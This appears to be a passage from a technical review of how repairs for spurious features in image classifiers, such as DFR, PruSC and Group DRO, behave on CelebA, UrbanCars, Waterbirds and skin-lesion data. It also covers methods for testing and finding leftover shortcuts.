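| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The paper defines the worst group as the one that did worst before the repair, so it reports a rise from 64.4% to 85.8%. By the usual definition, worst-group accuracy rose only to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the new worst group. The repaired model calls 22% of them malignant, up from 6%. (The later comparison with PruSC lists the same 77.7% for DFR, with the same margin, although the unrepaired model there scored 34.4%. Le and colleagues may therefore have reused the old figure.)

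To see what the model responded to, they drew class activation maps. Before the last layer, a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, each with a coarse map of where in the image it is active. The class activation map adds these up, using the last layer's weights:

$$M(u,v) = \sum_{k} w_k\, a_k(u,v)$$

where $a_k(u,v)$ is the activity of channel $k$ at position $(u,v)$ and $w_k$ is its weight. DFR had set 96% of the weights to zero, including those of channels that responded only to patches or image edges. But in two of the three examples in the paper, the map still highlighted the patch as well as the lesion. Some channels that kept large weights responded to the lesion when it was alone and switched to the patch when there was one. A last layer can only keep or drop such a channel as a whole.

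These examples are suggestive but not conclusive. Le and colleagues say that the maps may not be accurate enough and that the findings may not carry over to other data sets.

The accuracies in the table may be better evidence. Pasting a patch onto a malignant lesion barely changed the original model's accuracy (65.0% compared with 64.4%), but after the repair it raised accuracy from 85.8% to 98.6%. If the researchers chose at random which lesions to alter, the patch must have caused this increase. In the balanced data, every pasted patch was on a malignant lesion and every natural patch on a benign one. The new last layer may therefore have learned to treat pasted patches as a sign of malignant lesions and natural patches as a sign of benign ones. That would also explain why it does so much better on benign lesions with a patch than on those without. If so, the editing introduced a new spurious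 feature, even though the groups were the same size.

### Several spurious features at once

Real images usually contain more than one feature that correlates with the label. Le and colleagues tested PruSC on CelebA with six attributes, one at a time. For each attribute, they divided the test images into four groups by hair colour and that attribute, then took the lowest accuracy among the groups.

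| Attribute | Standard training | Group DRO | PruSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 48.5% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| No beard | 42.3% | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| Heavy makeup | 79.0% | 88.9% | 88.7% |
| Lipstick | 79.1% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Young | 88.2% | 85.7% | 82.0% |
| Pale skin | 87.1% | 87.4% | 89.0% |

Group DRO received labels only for gender. Its gains for beards, makeup and lipstick probably come from the close link between these attributes and gender.

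The drop for age, mentioned earlier, comes from older people without blond hair, whom the original model classified correctly in 90.9% of cases. That figure fell to 84.5% with Group DRO, 81.4% with PruSC and 79.1% with DFR. Perhaps the repaired models mistake grey hair for blond more often. This group makes up a fifth of the test set, so sampling error can't explain the drop, but a developer who measured only the four groups defined by gender would have missed it. (Le and colleagues also report a gain in the rarest age group. Their training counts for age seem to have the hair colours swapped, so that group is probably young people without blond hair, who are the largest group in the test set.)

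In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, the data set of urban and country cars mentioned earlier, to study the problem under controlled conditions. The background and the nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of training images. Both fail to match in only 20 of the 8,000 images (0.25%).

They then provided several methods with labels for the background, the object or both. The accuracies below are derived from the gaps they report. Each column shows the average for the two kinds of car.

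| Method | Labels used | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Validation only | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | Background | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | Object | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO | Both | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Balanced subsample | Object | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| DFR | Background | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
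| DFR | Object | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| DFR | Both | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

When the subsample was balanced using labels for the object alone, the model trained on it lost 49 points of accuracy on images where only the background misleads. Its accuracy on the hardest images still rose by two points, so a developer who looked only at those would have seen a small improvement. Li and colleagues therefore report all three accuracy gaps instead of relying on worst-group accuracy.

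The evidence that DFR has the same side effect is weaker. According to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the test set has 500 images, so each column above is based on about 125. DFR's losses of 3 to 4 points on the feature without labels amount to three to five images. Group DRO's losses of 17 and 18 points are too large to be noise.

### Why one group loses when another gains

Li and colleagues describe these results as the model relying more on the remaining shortcut. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that a group can lose accuracy even if that reliance stays the same. In a simplified linear model, the decision depends on a sum:

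$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{mislead}} s_j$$

Here $s_{\text{core}}$ is the strength of the core feature. Of the spurious features that the model still uses, one sum covers those that agree with the label and the other covers those that point to the wrong one. The model is right when $M$ is positive.

Suppose the core feature has strength 1, the background 2 and the object 1.5. If only the object misleads, $M$ is $1 + 2 - 1.5 = 1.5$, and the model is right. After a repair removes the background's influence, $M$ is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, and the model is wrong. The model uses the object as before, but the background no longer offsets it. When both mislead, the repair raises $M$ from −2.5 to −0.5, so the worst case improves.

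Alavi tested this on photographs by adding a watermark to Waterbirds as a second spurious feature. After training on images with randomly swapped backgrounds, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% where only the watermark was misleading, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. Removing both features brought it to 98.2%. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI tools helped to draft the proofs and run the experiments, so its results need independent confirmation. However, the simple sum accounts for the pattern in UrbanCars.

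Developers who have labels for the spurious feature can also vary how often it matches the class in the test data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tests each model with the training correlation kept, removed and reversed. A model that ignores the feature should do about equally well on all three test sets. The reversed set is the hardest test, because the shortcut usually gives the wrong answer there.

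### Editing the input

A more direct test is to change the suspected feature in an image, leave everything else alone, and compare the model's predictions before and after. This shows whether the feature affects the output, which an activation map can't show, and it doesn't require naturally occurring minority examples.

Li and colleagues used such an edit to expose a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, so the researchers added a similar one to every validation image. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. They also tested a network trained on stylised images to reduce its reliance on texture. The watermark raised this network's accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary network. It is not clear that the stylised network relied on watermarks more, because the test included only 50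 carton images and the watermark reduced its accuracy over all classes by less.

Counting changed predictions can miss a shortcut. If the core feature and three spurious features each add 1 to the score, reversing one spurious feature lowers the score from 4 to 2 without changing the prediction. Alavi trained networks on images with eight spurious features and found that a test based on changed predictions detected none of them in three of five runs. A test based on changes in the score found all eight.

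Any edit can disturb a model a little, so the test also needs a control. For background swaps, the control could be a swap between two backgrounds of the same kind. When Alavi's controls were unrelated changes, such as cropping, the test flagged 10 of 30 harmless edits. With matched controls it flagged none, though Alavi introduced these only after seeing the problem.

Someone also has to check the edits themselves. Alavi's automatic editor rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background. Suppose 6% of predictions change but only 30% of the edits worked. If the failed edits had no effect, the prediction changed for 20% of the successful edits. The pasted patches on skin lesions illustrate why a developer who repairs a model with one kind of artificial edit should test it with another kind or with natural examples.

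With audited edits, a developer can put a limit on the error. If the model gets an edited image wrong, either it was already wrong on the original or the edit changed its answer. Apart from sampling error, this gives

$$\text{error after a valid edit} \;\le\; \text{error before} + \frac{\text{share of predictions changed}}{1-\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the share of accepted edits that altered the object itself. With a 2% error rate, 3% changed predictions and a $\delta$ of 6%, the limit is 5.2%. In Alavi's Waterbirds test the limits were 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured errors were below 2%. The limit assumes that the automatic check doesn't favour some images over others, and it covers only features that someone thought to edit.

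### Searching for failures

To find features nobody has thought of, a developer can look for patterns in the repaired model's mistakes. Alavi automated this in four steps:

1. Collect held-out images that the model gets wrong or is unsure about, and training images that it classifies correctly with high confidence.
2. Have a vision-language model describe both sets.
3. Find the concepts that differ significantly between the two sets, and have a language model turn them into possible spurious features.
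4. Edit each suspected feature and measure how much the model's score changes.

The method for finding spurious features identified the background on Waterbirds, both spurious features on UrbanCars and gender on CelebA. It succeeded on four of five data sets under lenient rules and on two under strict ones, as judged by a keyword score fixed in advance. In one run on the watermarked Waterbirds, it found the watermark only after a repair had dealt with the model's reliance on the background. A strong shortcut can hide a weaker one, so a developer should repeat the search after each repair.

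Kumar's blurring test needs no language model. Blurring the training images changed a trained Waterbirds model's predictions for about 70% of the minority examples and 3.5% to 7.3% of the majority ones. The test flagged 462 images, 169 of them from minority groups, so a person would have to look through many false alarms. Kumar tried the test on only one data set, with one training run and an unrepaired model.

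*ShortcutProbe* (2025) searches the network's internal representation for shortcuts, using a varied set of images without group labels. According to the paper, group labels can't capture subtle shortcuts, such as reliance on certain pixels. Searches that start from the model's mistakes find nothing if the shortcut gives the right answer on every available image.

### Decoding the spurious feature after a repair

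Developers can train a classifier to predict the spurious feature from the repaired model's embeddings. This test can't show whether deep feature reweighting (DFR) has worked, because DFR retrains only the last layer and leaves the embeddings unchanged. To test the new last layer, developers have to compare the model's final scores, for example between images of waterbirds with water backgrounds and those with land backgrounds.

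When a repair does change the embeddings, decoding the spurious feature from them shows how much of it is left. It makes sense to test several layers, because *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that early layers contribute to the shortcut mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and later layers mostly by losing the core one. Le and colleagues plotted embeddings after two pruning repairs on CelebA. After contrastive weight pruning, the embeddings of people without blond hair still clustered by gender, although worst-group accuracy had risen. After PruSC, the genders were mixed. However, two-dimensional plots like these can hide information that a classifier would find.

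Later training can use any information about the spurious feature that remains in the embeddings, which may be why Deng and colleagues' repaired models lost their gains when standard training continued. Even if the feature is hard to decode from the embeddings, the repair may not last, because the model can learn the feature again from biased data. A more reliable test is to continue training a copy of the model on the data planned for the next update and then evaluate the copy again.
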